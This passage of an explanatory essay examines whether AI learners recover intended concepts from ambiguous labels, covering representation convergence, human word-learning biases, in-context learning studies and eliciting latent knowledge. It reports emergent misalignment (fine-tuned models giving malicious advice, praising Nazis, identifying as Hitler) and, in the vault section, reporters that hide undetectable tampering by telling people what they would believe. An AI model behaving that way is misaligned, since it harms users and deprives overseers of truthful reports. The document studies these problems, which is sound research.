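The second problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 4 layers each give 16 comparisons, and two with 12 layers each give 144. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of producing a high score by luck, the chance of at least one such score would rise from 15% to 76%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real increase is smaller, but it still favours deeper networks.

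Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the images, which destroys any real correspondence, and recalculating the score each time, including the search for the best layers. They count only the part of the original score that exceeds what shuffling usually produces as agreement. After this correction, the trend towards global agreement largely disappeared. The models still agreed significantly about which inputs are close neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same kind of correction, with 500 shuffles, to compare 12 language models with 17 vision models.

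Shared neighbourhoods are good evidence that models group ordinary examples in similar ways, but weaker evidence about how they would extend a concept to unusual cases, where the answer may depend on which of two distant groups is closer. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* cites a finding that measured agreement falls when researchers search a larger collection for the same number of neighbours, but stays stable when the number of neighbours grows in proportion. This suggests that the models agree better about broad groups than about the closest matches.

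The trend also does not clearly continue as models improve. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that, among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer come with a closer match to vision models. More detailed captions improved the match up to a point, but it stayed below the level for models of the same kind. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only under the nearest-neighbour measure.

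Two papers from October 2026 support different answers. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) show that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the models become. They also found that models combining vision and language made fewer mistakes when their components were better aligned.

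*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) takes a more favourable view. Its researchers left a vision model and a text model unchanged and connected them with a single linear map, fitted on 30,000 captioned photographs. A language model trained only on text then turned the converted image representations into captions. It captioned one photograph "A little kid eating a chocolate donut", where a person had written that a little girl was eating a chocolate doughnut. It captioned another "A cat is laying in a shoe rack", where a person had described a wire rack holding several pairs of shoes. The published captions are a selection, so they don't show how often the method works. In a related test, the right match came first 33.5% of the time with a text model of 11 million parameters, 40.0% with 109 million and 37.6% with 335 million, although each figure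 comes from one training run.

These results are compatible if an imperfect map can still carry over the main objects and actions in a scene. That would support the natural abstraction hypothesis for concepts like "child", "eating" and "doughnut", but it wouldn't show how well the hypothesis holds for finer distinctions.

There is also disagreement about what the models would be converging *on*. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained models have a similar structure but rejects the Platonic explanation as unclear. A probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, it argues, so representations cannot converge on it. As the paper describes their account, Huh and colleagues define an ideal world model by how often events occur together, using *pointwise mutual information*:

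PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

In the captioned training photographs, a smile and the word "HAPPY" each occur half the time, and always together. Their PMI is log₂ (0.5 / 0.25), or 1 bit, which is also the PMI of a smile with itself. A model therefore doesn't need to separate the smile from the word to reproduce these statistics perfectly. Like natural latents, this kind of convergence can help single out the intended concept only if the training data includes examples where the two features occur separately.

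### Patterns that networks share and people ignore

Agreement among networks doesn't establish the third claim, that they agree with people. The best-known reason for doubt is *adversarial examples*, images with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that the changes exploit real patterns in photographs, which help predict the labels but are easy to disturb. They trained a network on images altered so that only these fragile patterns matched the labels, and it did well on ordinary test images. The altered images also worked for networks with other designs. If this is right, photographs contain useful patterns that many networks find and people don't use, which fits the second claim but counts against the third.

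Defenders of the hypothesis reply that these networks are not yet good enough. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has suggested that very simple models are easy to understand, that somewhat better ones rely on confused concepts, and that models closer to human ability are easier to understand again. On this view, adversarial examples and the preference for texture over shape come from the confused middle stage. Olah also allows that models' concepts could become more alien again once models are much more capable than people, so convergence with human concepts might not last.

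Another reply is that people learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes in which texture alone is a poor guide, whereas most of these networks learned from still photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that making networks robust and understandable would require building human priors into their training. Training on moving scenes or building in human priors would provide information that the original images lacked.

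The hypothesis is hard to refute unless it specifies which learners it covers. If the claim is only that *most* learners find the same abstractions, a defender can dismiss any network that finds different ones as an exception. Wentworth has said that he isn't sure exactly which systems the hypothesis covers, but that the answer involves limited computing power and gradual selection, such as evolution or the training of neural networks.

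### Having a concept and having it picked out

Suppose all three claims are true, and a learner that already has human-like concepts of facial expressions and printed words receives the captioned faces. Both concepts pass Wentworth's quick test for a natural abstraction, which is whether people can usually tell what someone means from a few examples, without a definition. The labels therefore still fit two natural abstractions equally well.

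The natural abstraction hypothesis greatly shortens the list of candidates. Ten fully correlated features allow 2¹⁰²² candidate extensions, so choosing among them takes 1,022 bits. If only the face rule and the caption rule correspond to natural abstractions, the structure of the world supplies 1,021 of those bits and leaves one. The hypothesis also explains why nobody takes seriously concepts like "grue" or a preference that reverses with the length of the blockchain, since they wouldn't help a learner predict anything else.

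The 1,021 bits give some support to the view that the intended extension is usually recoverable. But the last bit determines the answer for every cross-type photograph, so a learner that gets it wrong misclassifies all of them. How much a short list helps therefore depends on how often two natural abstractions remain on it. Ordinary examples of "tree" or "cat" vary enough to eliminate most natural rivals. The captioned faces do not eliminate one natural rival, because their labels cover only two of the four combinations.

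Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a similar gap. They note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before hearing the word. Their theorem concerns that earlier work. They write that learners who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents over which parts of the world. Labels serve the same function as words, and they can fail to distinguish two latents even if the learner represents both perfectly.

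Philosophers call a related difficulty the *disjunction problem*. If an internal state becomes active for horses and also for cows on dark nights, does it represent horses, or "horses or cows on dark nights"? *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis cannot answer such questions, and suggests that researchers may need to examine how a system uses its representations in tasks. For the captioned faces, a feature active in every photograph labelled *happy* might represent the smile, the word, or "the smile or the word".

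Convergence between vision and language could even make it harder to separate the visual signs of a concept from its written name. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to connect images with text, has a neuron that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and also to the written word "spider". A network with a similar neuron for happiness would respond to both a smile and the word "HAPPY". Most people would recognise the network's concept, but it would not determine whether the network should go by the face or the caption when they disagree.

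The most natural candidate may also be the wrong one. Someone who teaches a learner the word "hot" with examples of baths, soups and summer days could mean either physical temperature or the feeling of warmth. Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent, while the feeling depends on human skin. In a hot car, a metal buckle and a cloth seat can have the same temperature, but the buckle feels much hotter. If the teacher wants to warn children about things that hurt to touch, a learner who prefers the more natural concept would favour the wrong extension.

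### "Alignment by default" and the literal reading

In "Alignment by Default" (2020), Wentworth applied these ideas to human values. In his argument, a model first learns to predict large amounts of unlabeled data. If the things people care about are natural abstractions, the model should end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Developers then train it with examples or feedback about what people want, and the easiest way for it to fit them may be to use that representation. That a system would act on a concept it represents is a further assumption.

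Wentworth gave this outcome a probability of about 10%. He gave the first stage around a 70% chance of producing a simple representation of human values, and the second stage a 10–20% chance of working if it did, which multiply to 7–14%. He later explained that the 70% was for the hypothesis being true and the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, being natural abstractions. By then he had raised it to 85% or more. He was less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, partly because they can vary greatly between cultures.

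He was therefore mostly optimistic that the learner would have the concepts, but his doubts were mostly about whether the labels would pick them out. A model that can represent human values can probably also represent what people say about them. If the feedback consists of people's judgments, the concept of what people say will usually fit it better than the concept of human values, including when people are mistaken.

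Mistaken labels can favour the unintended rule, which is a worse problem than the one with the captioned faces, where the labels favour neither rule. Suppose that people rate 1,000 outcomes as good or bad, and that in 50 cases they rate a bad outcome as good because it looks good. The rule "what the raters approve of" fits every label. The rule "what is actually good" fits only 950, and a learner has to treat the other 50 as errors. With a 5% error rate, the probability of these labels under the second rule is 0.95⁹⁵⁰ × 0.05⁵⁰, or about 1 in 2²⁸⁶. If each extra bit of description halves a rule's prior probability, the intended rule can be the more probable one only if describing "what the raters approve of" takes at least 286 bits more than describing "what is actually good". Ten times as many ratings with the same proportion of mistakes would raise the required difference to 2,864 bits.

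If the 50 errors were random, no rule could predict them from the outcomes, and the literal rule would lose its advantage. One suggestion is therefore to use feedback that is too noisy for the learner to model the raters, but still accurate enough to point to human values. A critic replied that this amounts to solving the problem of getting a model to report what it knows instead of what people would believe, which probably takes more than suitably noisy data.

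Armstrong conjectures that, for the videos of happy people, the intended reading ranks just behind the literal one. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis well, since a capable learner would have the concepts in both readings anyway. But a high rank doesn't guarantee a high probability. In the example of the 1,000 ratings, if the intended rule and the top-ranked rule were equally likely beforehand, the intended rule could rank second out of billions and still be 2²⁸⁶ times less likely than the first.

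If Armstrong is right, ordinary training that selects the single best-fitting rule would usually choose the literal one. A method that kept the best few candidates could show people both readings and let them choose the intended one with a single answer. ACE and DivDis keep several candidates, but they require each one to fit the labels, so they would reject the intended rule here unless they allowed for mistakes in the ratings.

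## Whether pretraining supplies a human-like bias

A learner can learn from the structure of the world that expressions and captions are separate things, but it learns little about which of them people tend to ask about. It can learn much more about that from human writing and photographs, because people chose what to describe, name and leave out. The strongest argument that learners can usually recover the intended extension starts from this fact. A model pretrained on vast amounts of human text and images has already seen thousands of concepts as people extend them, so a few ambiguous examples should be enough for it to guess what someone means, much as they are for another person.

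*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that language models need far more data than people do, which suggests that they lack human-like biases. But it also notes that pretraining can give a model biases that let it learn later tasks from very few examples.

### How children settle on a meaning

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out in 1960 that a new word could in principle refer to any of endlessly many things. A toy's name, for example, might apply only to things that match the toy in shape, colour, texture, size or some combination of these, which already gives 15 possible meanings. Yet psychologists have found that children can link a new word to a meaning after hearing it once or twice, as Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) recount in *Would you still call this Dax?*

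Children rely heavily on biases to work out what a new word means. Their *shape bias* leads them to extend a new name to things of the same shape, even if they differ in colour, texture or size. Their *mutual exclusivity bias* leads them to assume that each object has one name, so they attach an unfamiliar word to an unfamiliar object. Psychologists also describe a *whole-object bias*. A child who hears a new word as a rabbit runs past will usually take it to mean the rabbit, rather than its ears or its running.

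These biases give the right answers because adults share them. A child with an equally strong bias towards colour would settle on meanings just as quickly but get many of them wrong. Children also hear the same word in many different situations, and even infants can use what those situations have in common to narrow down its meaning. The captioned faces lack this variety. Word learning is good evidence that a shared prior can replace many examples, but it doesn't show that models trained on human data share the prior.

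### When the choice of examples is informative

A learner can prefer one rule to another even when every example fits both. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) studied this with the *number game* in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*. Players see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept, then judge which other numbers belong to it.

Suppose the examples are 2 and 8, which are both even numbers and powers of two. If someone picked them at random from the concept, each had a probability of 1/50 under "even numbers" but 1/7 under "powers of two", since the range contains only seven powers of two. Two examples therefore favour the narrower concept by a factor of about 51, and four would favour it by about 2,600. Psychologists call this the *size principle*. The principle depends on how the teacher chose the examples, which the earlier argument about labels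 took as given.

The size principle helps less with the captioned faces. Suppose a learner sees only photographs labelled *happy*, assumes someone picked them at random from the concept, and thinks all four combinations of face and caption are equally common in the world.

| Rule for *happy* | Probability that one example is a smile captioned "HAPPY" | Probability that ten are |
|---|---|---|
| Face and caption both say so | 1 | 1 |
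| Go by the face | 1/2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Go by the caption | 1/2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Either one says so | 1/3 | 1 in 59,049 |

Ten examples strongly favour the rule that requires both features, although few owners would want that rule. They don't change the relative odds of the face rule and the caption rule.

Bazigaran and Sohn gave 255 sets of example numbers to o1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, and compared its answers with existing data from people. After seeing only the number 15, people extended the concept to nearby numbers and to multiples of five, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. Of the statistical models the researchers tried, the one that ignored prior beliefs and picked the concept with the highest likelihood matched o1-mini best and people worst. This rule explains why o1-mini rarely went beyond 15, because the concept "only 15" gives the example 15 a probability of 1,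 the highest possible. With four examples, o1-mini's answers matched the researchers' full Bayesian model about as well as people's did.

*Uncovering Implicit Bias in Large Language Models with Concept Learning Dataset* (2025) reports that some language models learn concepts such as "fewer than half" less accurately than concepts such as "more than half". People show a similar pattern, taking longer to check statements with phrases such as "fewer than half".

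### A general sense of what things have in common

Some of the best support for the opposing view comes from language models. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, gave models lists of four words from a category, such as birds or sports. The models had between one and seven billion parameters and were trained only to predict text. In every model, the lists raised the probability of further members of the category more than that of other words.

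To find out how the models did this, Lepori and colleagues measured how the internal representation of the last word changed when the other three came before it. They called this change d′ and tried to predict it from s, the average of the four words' representations on their own:

d′ ≈ A s

The matrix A can stretch some features and shrink others, so it might give more weight to whether something is a bird than to whether the second letter of its name is a vowel. The researchers compared it with a pure rotation, which leaves every feature's weight unchanged, and with a small neural network that could adjust the weights for each list. On new lists, the single matrix did much better than the rotation and at least as well as the network. It also did better than the rotation on categories left out of the fitting.

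This suggests that the models had learned in general which features matter when people group things, and reused that knowledge for each new list. That is close to what the opposing view predicts. But most of the categories were probably familiar, and a fixed weighting is the same for every teacher. If four words name birds that are also national emblems, the matrix may favour "bird" even when the teacher means "national emblem".

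### Ambiguous examples given to people and models

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models directly. In one of its six tasks, a sentence such as "The researcher is in the museum" gets the label X either because it mentions a person or because it mentions an indoor place. Participants saw one example of each class, both of which fitted either rule, and then labelled a third sentence.

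When the instructions did not name the relevant feature, people and many of the models got about 50% right, which is what guessing would give. The exception was a task where the relevant feature was negation (whether someone "may" or "may not" be somewhere), on which people got every answer right but the models did not. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation may stand out to people but not to models. On the other tasks, people shared no bias strong enough to settle which feature was meant, so a model that copied them perfectly would still have had to guess.

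The researchers also let participants see up to 20 examples, each followed by the correct answer. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of separating the rules, so five examples leave the task ambiguous one time in 16. The best model, text-davinci-002, learned the rules more accurately than people did, although fatigue may have affected the human scores. OpenAI had trained it with human feedback, and neither large size nor this kind of training was enough alone.

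A small amount of further training could replace the human feedback. Tamkin and colleagues trained davinci, a large model that had not had such feedback, on 272 sets of ambiguous examples from four of the tasks. Davinci then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Training on similar but unambiguous examples made no difference. The model had apparently learned to use examples to tell rules apart, which helps only when some of the examples fit one rule but not another.

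In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested how language models classify texts when two rules fit every example they are given. They put 16 labelled texts in a model's prompt, such as positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. They then had the model label 1,200 texts for which the two rules gave different answers, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both davinci and text-davinci-002 had a strong bias towards classifying reviews by sentiment rather than by topic, length or punctuation. Most people would probably also classify them by sentiment.

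The pattern changed when the intended task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Davinci tended to rely on superficial features, such as whether the two sentences shared words, while text-davinci-002 tended to rely on meaning. The difference may come from text-davinci-002's training to follow instructions, although the two models also had different pretraining data. On toxic comments, neither model had a clear preference. So the bias was human-like for some tasks, and for others it may have depended on training after pretraining.

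Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the other feature. The table shows the percentage of sentence-pair test cases in which text-davinci-002 followed the feature the user wanted.

| Feature the user wants | No help | Descriptive label words | An instruction | Eight examples that separate the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
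| Sentence length | 27.3% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| Negation words | 34.7% | 33.8% | 63.4% | 35.4% |
| Shared words | 39.2% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 51.9% |

The last column is the most surprising. By the earlier calculation, eight cross-type labels with a 5% error rate should favour the wanted rule by a factor of about 17 billion. Yet the model followed the negation words in only 35.4% of cases, barely more often than without those examples. A pretrained bias can therefore persist despite evidence that should be decisive, which helps users who want the usual task but harms those who want a different one.

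People can easily add information through descriptive labels without noticing. Replacing the labels 1 and 0 with words for the two kinds of text raised the model's use of the feature they named from 28.7% to 95.5%. For the captioned faces, the labels *happy* and *sad* describe both the expression and the word, whereas *smiling* and *frowning* would describe only the expression.

### New objects and more recent models

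Later studies have tested vision-language models, which take both images and text. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) taught Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o made-up names for simple toys. In one test, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and the models had to name a yellow cube. The test has the same structure as the one with captioned faces, with shape and colour in place of face and caption.

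On average, the models had a moderate preference for shape, as people do, but its strength varied with the presentation. It was generally stronger when the models learned the names from pictures than from written descriptions. In descriptions, the models leaned towards whichever feature came first, so "an object that has color red and shape cube" could lead to a different extension from the same phrase with the features reversed. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may be drawing a reasonable conclusion from how people write, since writers often put the more important detail first. The order would still influence the result if the teacher didn't intend it to signal importance.

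In another test, the models saw three objects with the same shape, colour and name. When the examples were in text, Claude and GPT-4o did not extend the name to objects that matched only in shape or only in colour. This fits the size principle. If toys came in five equally common colours and "dax" meant any cube, three randomly chosen daxes would all be red only 1 time in 125.

To test how far a new name extends, Tür and colleagues gave made-up names to 90 objects, some familiar and some invented, then altered each object in up to 20 steps. Thirty people and five models rated from 1 to 7 whether the altered object could have the same name. People and models largely agreed about which kinds of change mattered most, with missing or added parts mattering much more than a new colour. The rank correlation between the people's ratings and a model's ranged from about 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the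 model.

But the models applied the name much more broadly than people did. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. A rank correlation doesn't capture this difference, because two raters can put objects in the same order and still draw the boundary of a concept in different places. When one of the models, Qwen2-VL, rated pairs of completely different objects, it most often gave a 3 but gave a 6 in 30% of cases, so part of the difference may come from a tendency to agree with the question.

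Models can also resemble one another more than they resemble people. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), the judgements of GPT-4o and Claude correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82 but with people's at only 0.26 to 0.51, and even 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Checking one model's extension of a concept against another's could therefore give false reassurance. None of these studies used the strongest models available in late 2026, which may do better.

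### Knowing what to ask

Pretraining can also help in *active learning*, where a model chooses which examples people should label, often those it is least sure about. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training birds appeared against the matching background. With a pretrained network, labelling uncertain images gave 11 percentage points higher accuracy than labelling random ones, and reached the final accuracy of random labelling with a fifth as many labels.

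The same kind of network without pretraining gained nothing from choosing its own images, and sometimes did worse. The pretrained networks selected images with mismatched birds and backgrounds far more often than chance. Their representations also separated the type of bird from the type of background much more cleanly, which may be why they could recognise the unusual combinations. The gain was smaller, at 2 percentage points, on another dataset, in which buildings tended to appear with people and trees without them.

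Other results mostly agree. *Plex* (2022) reports that pretrained models needed 20% to 30% fewer labels when images were chosen this way. But in *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), using a pretrained network to select images made one method worse. That experiment trained a different network from scratch on the selected images, so the benefit may depend on the same model selecting the images and learning from them.

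In these experiments, pretraining helped the model find a good question, and people then supplied the answer. The training data also included some exceptions to the correlation from the start, so the results don't show what would happen if the correlation were perfect.

### Adding people's sense of similarity

If pretraining already gave networks a human-like sense of similarity, no one would need to add it. An earlier paper, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), found that scaling up networks trained on ImageNet made them better at classifying images but did not consistently bring them closer to people's judgements of similarity.

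Researchers at Google DeepMind tried adding those judgements directly. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes tests in which people and networks picked the odd one out of three images. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish. Most of the networks chose the cat, because they relied more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

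The researchers already had millions of such judgements from people, but these covered only a few thousand images. Training a large network on so few images would have made it forget much of what it knew. They therefore worked in three steps:

1. They kept a pretrained network, SigLIP, unchanged and trained a small linear *adapter* on its output to reproduce people's choices.
2. They used the adapted network to make millions of similar choices about a million other images. The resulting dataset is called AligNet.
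3. They trained other networks on these choices.

The retrained networks matched people's judgments much more often. They also performed better at learning a category from a single image and when the kind of image changed. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) also describes a separate check in which people rated 200 pairs of images on which an AligNet model and a comparison model disagreed most. People consistently gave higher ratings to the pairs that the AligNet model treated as more similar.

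AligNet provides evidence that pretraining supplies some of the human bias but not all of it. The powerful pretrained network it started with still differed systematically from people. However, an adapter that could only reweight and combine the network's existing features corrected much of the difference, and the correction carried over to new images. The network had apparently learned the features that people use but weighted them differently.

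The judgements that filled this gap were about similarity in general, and no one stated what they wanted a particular classifier to do. In the terms used earlier, the judgements are therefore further data that improves the prior.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

A model can also learn a human-like generalisation that its developers don't want. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the alignment researcher Owain Evans described *emergent misalignment*, which he and his colleagues discovered. They *fine-tuned* a well-behaved language model (briefly trained it further on a narrow dataset) to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and in one case praising the Nazis.

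At least two extensions fit this training data. The model could write insecure code and behave well otherwise, or it could become malicious in general. Evans said that no one can fully explain why models tend towards the second, since neural networks can learn very specific behaviours. His leading idea is that a chatbot plays a character, and that training changes which character it plays. Someone who sabotages Python code but is otherwise honest and kind would be very strange, and such characters hardly appear in the pretraining data. Generally malicious characters are much more common. Both kinds would write the same insecure code, so more examples of it would not change their relative odds.

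Adding good examples can change which unintended extension a model learns. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that included something harmful if they contained fish or seafood and were otherwise normal. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The normal recipes had ruled out a character who was malicious about everything, but still allowed one who was malicious about anything to do with the sea. A safety test that never mentioned the sea would have missed the problem.

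In another experiment, researchers trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to identify as him and express his political views, which the researchers had kept out of the data. If each such fact were true of half of all people, independently of the others, 33 would be enough to identify one person among eight billion. The experiment is strong evidence that pretraining can settle an extension from a few examples, as the opposing view claims. It also shows that someone who checked every training example for harmful content could still fail to predict the result.

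According to Evans, larger models don't seem to avoid emergent misalignment, although he said that the effect of size is not well understood. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for less serious habits. The Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on the same examples, and all three learned accidental patterns from them, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model was the most affected, but the effect on the larger ones was still significant.

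### Blocking a concept during training

Developers can sometimes change which extension a model learns without changing any examples or labels. Casademunt and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025, called *concept ablation fine-tuning*. It relies on the fact that a model often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. The developers look for directions that correspond to concepts they don't want the model to use, then remove them while it trains. If h is the list of activations at some point in the network and u is a direction of length 1, the model continues with

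h′ = h − (h · u) u

which leaves nothing along u.

Suppose a network represents the caption along one direction and the expression along another. If the developers remove the caption direction during training, the network can't use it to fit the labels and has to rely on the expression. This changes the prior without changing the photographs or labels. Casademunt and colleagues applied this method to emergent misalignment, among other problems, and reported that it made misaligned answers much rarer.

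The method works best when the concepts have separate directions. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.6, removing the caption direction also shortens the expression signal to 80% of its original length, because √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If the network uses a single direction for happiness in both faces and words, removing it destroys both signals. Someone also has to decide that the caption is the unwanted concept, which is further human input, much like cropping the photographs to show only the faces. The developers provide this input by editing the network rather than by labelling an image.

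### A small pale fellow

A model also needs to notice when a description leaves out something important. In 2026 Armstrong tested this with a variation on the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and says it isn't human because it is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that the fellow fits the definition. Armstrong asked Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, who was right.

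Claude sided with the second listener. It recognised the similarity to the story of Plato and Diogenes and said that a plucked bird would have made a better objection, but it never considered that the small pale fellow might be one. Armstrong takes this as a sign that language models can discuss concepts well but don't question whether the description they are given identifies the right features.

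Armstrong's test consisted of one prompt and one answer, which he didn't compare with people's answers. He acknowledges that the wording was misleading, which was the point of the test. Many human readers would probably also take a "fellow" to be a person. The test illustrates a possible weakness but gives almost no evidence of how common it is.

*QuestBench* (2025) provides broader evidence, though from older models. It mixed complete reasoning problems with ones that lacked a necessary piece of information, and most of the models had difficulty telling them apart. How well they recognised that something was missing was only weakly related to how well they identified what it was. A model with a good prior may therefore still choose an extension confidently when it should ask for the missing information.

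### Whether pretraining data is "beyond the training data"

A preference learned in pretraining comes from the training data only if "training data" includes the pretraining corpus. If it does, the opposing view, that the training data are enough, is right about many ordinary cases. For example, GPT-3 classified reviews by sentiment without being instructed to, and small language models recognised common categories from four words.

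Pretraining data includes many statements by people about what they want, but usually not a statement by this owner about this task. Suppose that 95% of people who label captioned portraits *happy* or *sad* want to classify the faces, and that a model has learned this perfectly. If everyone gives it the same photographs, labels and instructions, choosing the face rule will satisfy 95% of them, and no other choice will satisfy more. More pretraining cannot raise that figure, but a more specific instruction could, as could one answer about a photograph whose face and caption disagree.

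Misclassifying holiday photographs for one owner in 20 may be acceptable if it avoids having to ask. Evans argues that a chatbot with a billion users has to meet a much higher standard for misaligned behaviour, because even a one-in-1,000 chance of it would affect a great many people.

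## Concepts whose extension people have not settled or cannot check

The owner of a face classifier can look at a smiling face captioned "SAD" and say whether it should count as *happy*, even if they have never thought about such photographs before. For other concepts, people may give a wrong answer because they can't tell what is true, or they may have no answer yet.

| Kind of question | Example | What happens when someone asks people |
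|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Is a smiling face captioned "SAD" *happy*? | They say what they want |
| Uncheckable | Is the diamond still in the vault, or does the camera show a fake? | They may be wrong, although a right answer exists |
| Unsettled | Is extremely thin air at 1,000 °C *hot*? | They have to decide what they mean |

A question can move from one row to another. A better camera might let people check on the diamond, and people who use "hot" for two different things can agree on which one a weather report should give. But an uncheckable question requires a learner that applies the concept more reliably than the people who taught it, while an unsettled question requires someone to decide what the concept covers.

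### A diamond that only looks safe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A *predictor* receives the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, and a sequence that replaced the diamond with a convincing fake would look as good on video as one that protected the diamond.

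To predict that video correctly, the predictor would presumably have to represent the swap somewhere in its computations. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is how to get such facts out. Engineers can add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two reporters would get all of these scenes right:

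- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The predictor might track what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The translator finds the points where the diamond is and looks up which of these descriptions fits.
- The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

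The two reporters give different answers only when tampering is too good for people to notice. "The diamond is there" and "a person would believe the diamond is there" are therefore fully correlated in training, and an undetectable theft is a cross-type example. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about chatbots. Training one on a list of correct answers does not favor telling the truth over telling people what they already think is true.

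Cross-type labels help with the captioned faces but make things worse in the vault. People who saw the video of a fake diamond would label it *safe*, which favours the human simulator. The owners know they want the truth, but they can't correctly label the cases that matter.

Training two reporters that disagree doesn't necessarily help either, because people can't tell from the video which one is right. In measurement-tampering tests, Daniels and colleagues could tell which head to trust only by assuming something about when tampering happens.

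### Better labels and better priors

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to produce labels that a human simulator would get wrong. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the result. If the operator exploits a weakness in the camera system that people could find but the observer doesn't think to check, the observer would call the diamond safe while the operator knows it isn't. A reporter that copies the observer would get this example wrong.

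A reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, would answer correctly, but it would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, so that the reporter would miss fewer of these attacks. The problem would remain if the predictor learns something that the assistants can't explain without much more computing power than it took to train the predictor.

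Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a prior that favours the direct translator over the human simulator when both fit the labels.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason | Translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, but the model of people does not |
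| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating people may be cheap for the questions used in training |
| Reliance on the predictor's last steps | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the final video | A reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it is clear that people will *believe* the diamond is safe |

As an example of the last row, suppose a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then decides whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not that it will be safe. A reporter that stops as soon as either fact is certain stops before the robber decides, and gives the wrong answer if the theft goes ahead.

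The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, later held a contest for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Many situations produce the same video, so a human simulator's answers should vary less than the truth does. But a reporter could treat the predictor's internal state as a random number and use it to choose among the situations that a person would find plausible. Its answers would then vary as much as desired without being more accurate.

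Christiano and colleagues count a proposal as a failure if they can describe any plausible case in which it goes wrong, however rare. Their counterexamples are good evidence that none of these priors guarantees an honest reporter, but they don't show how often training would produce a dishonest one. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would turn out honest, and they considered a penalty on computing time more promising than the other ideas. The strict and practical conclusions about captioned faces differ in the same way, but experiments are harder here. To measure how often a reporter is honest about undetectable tampering, researchers need another way to know the truth.

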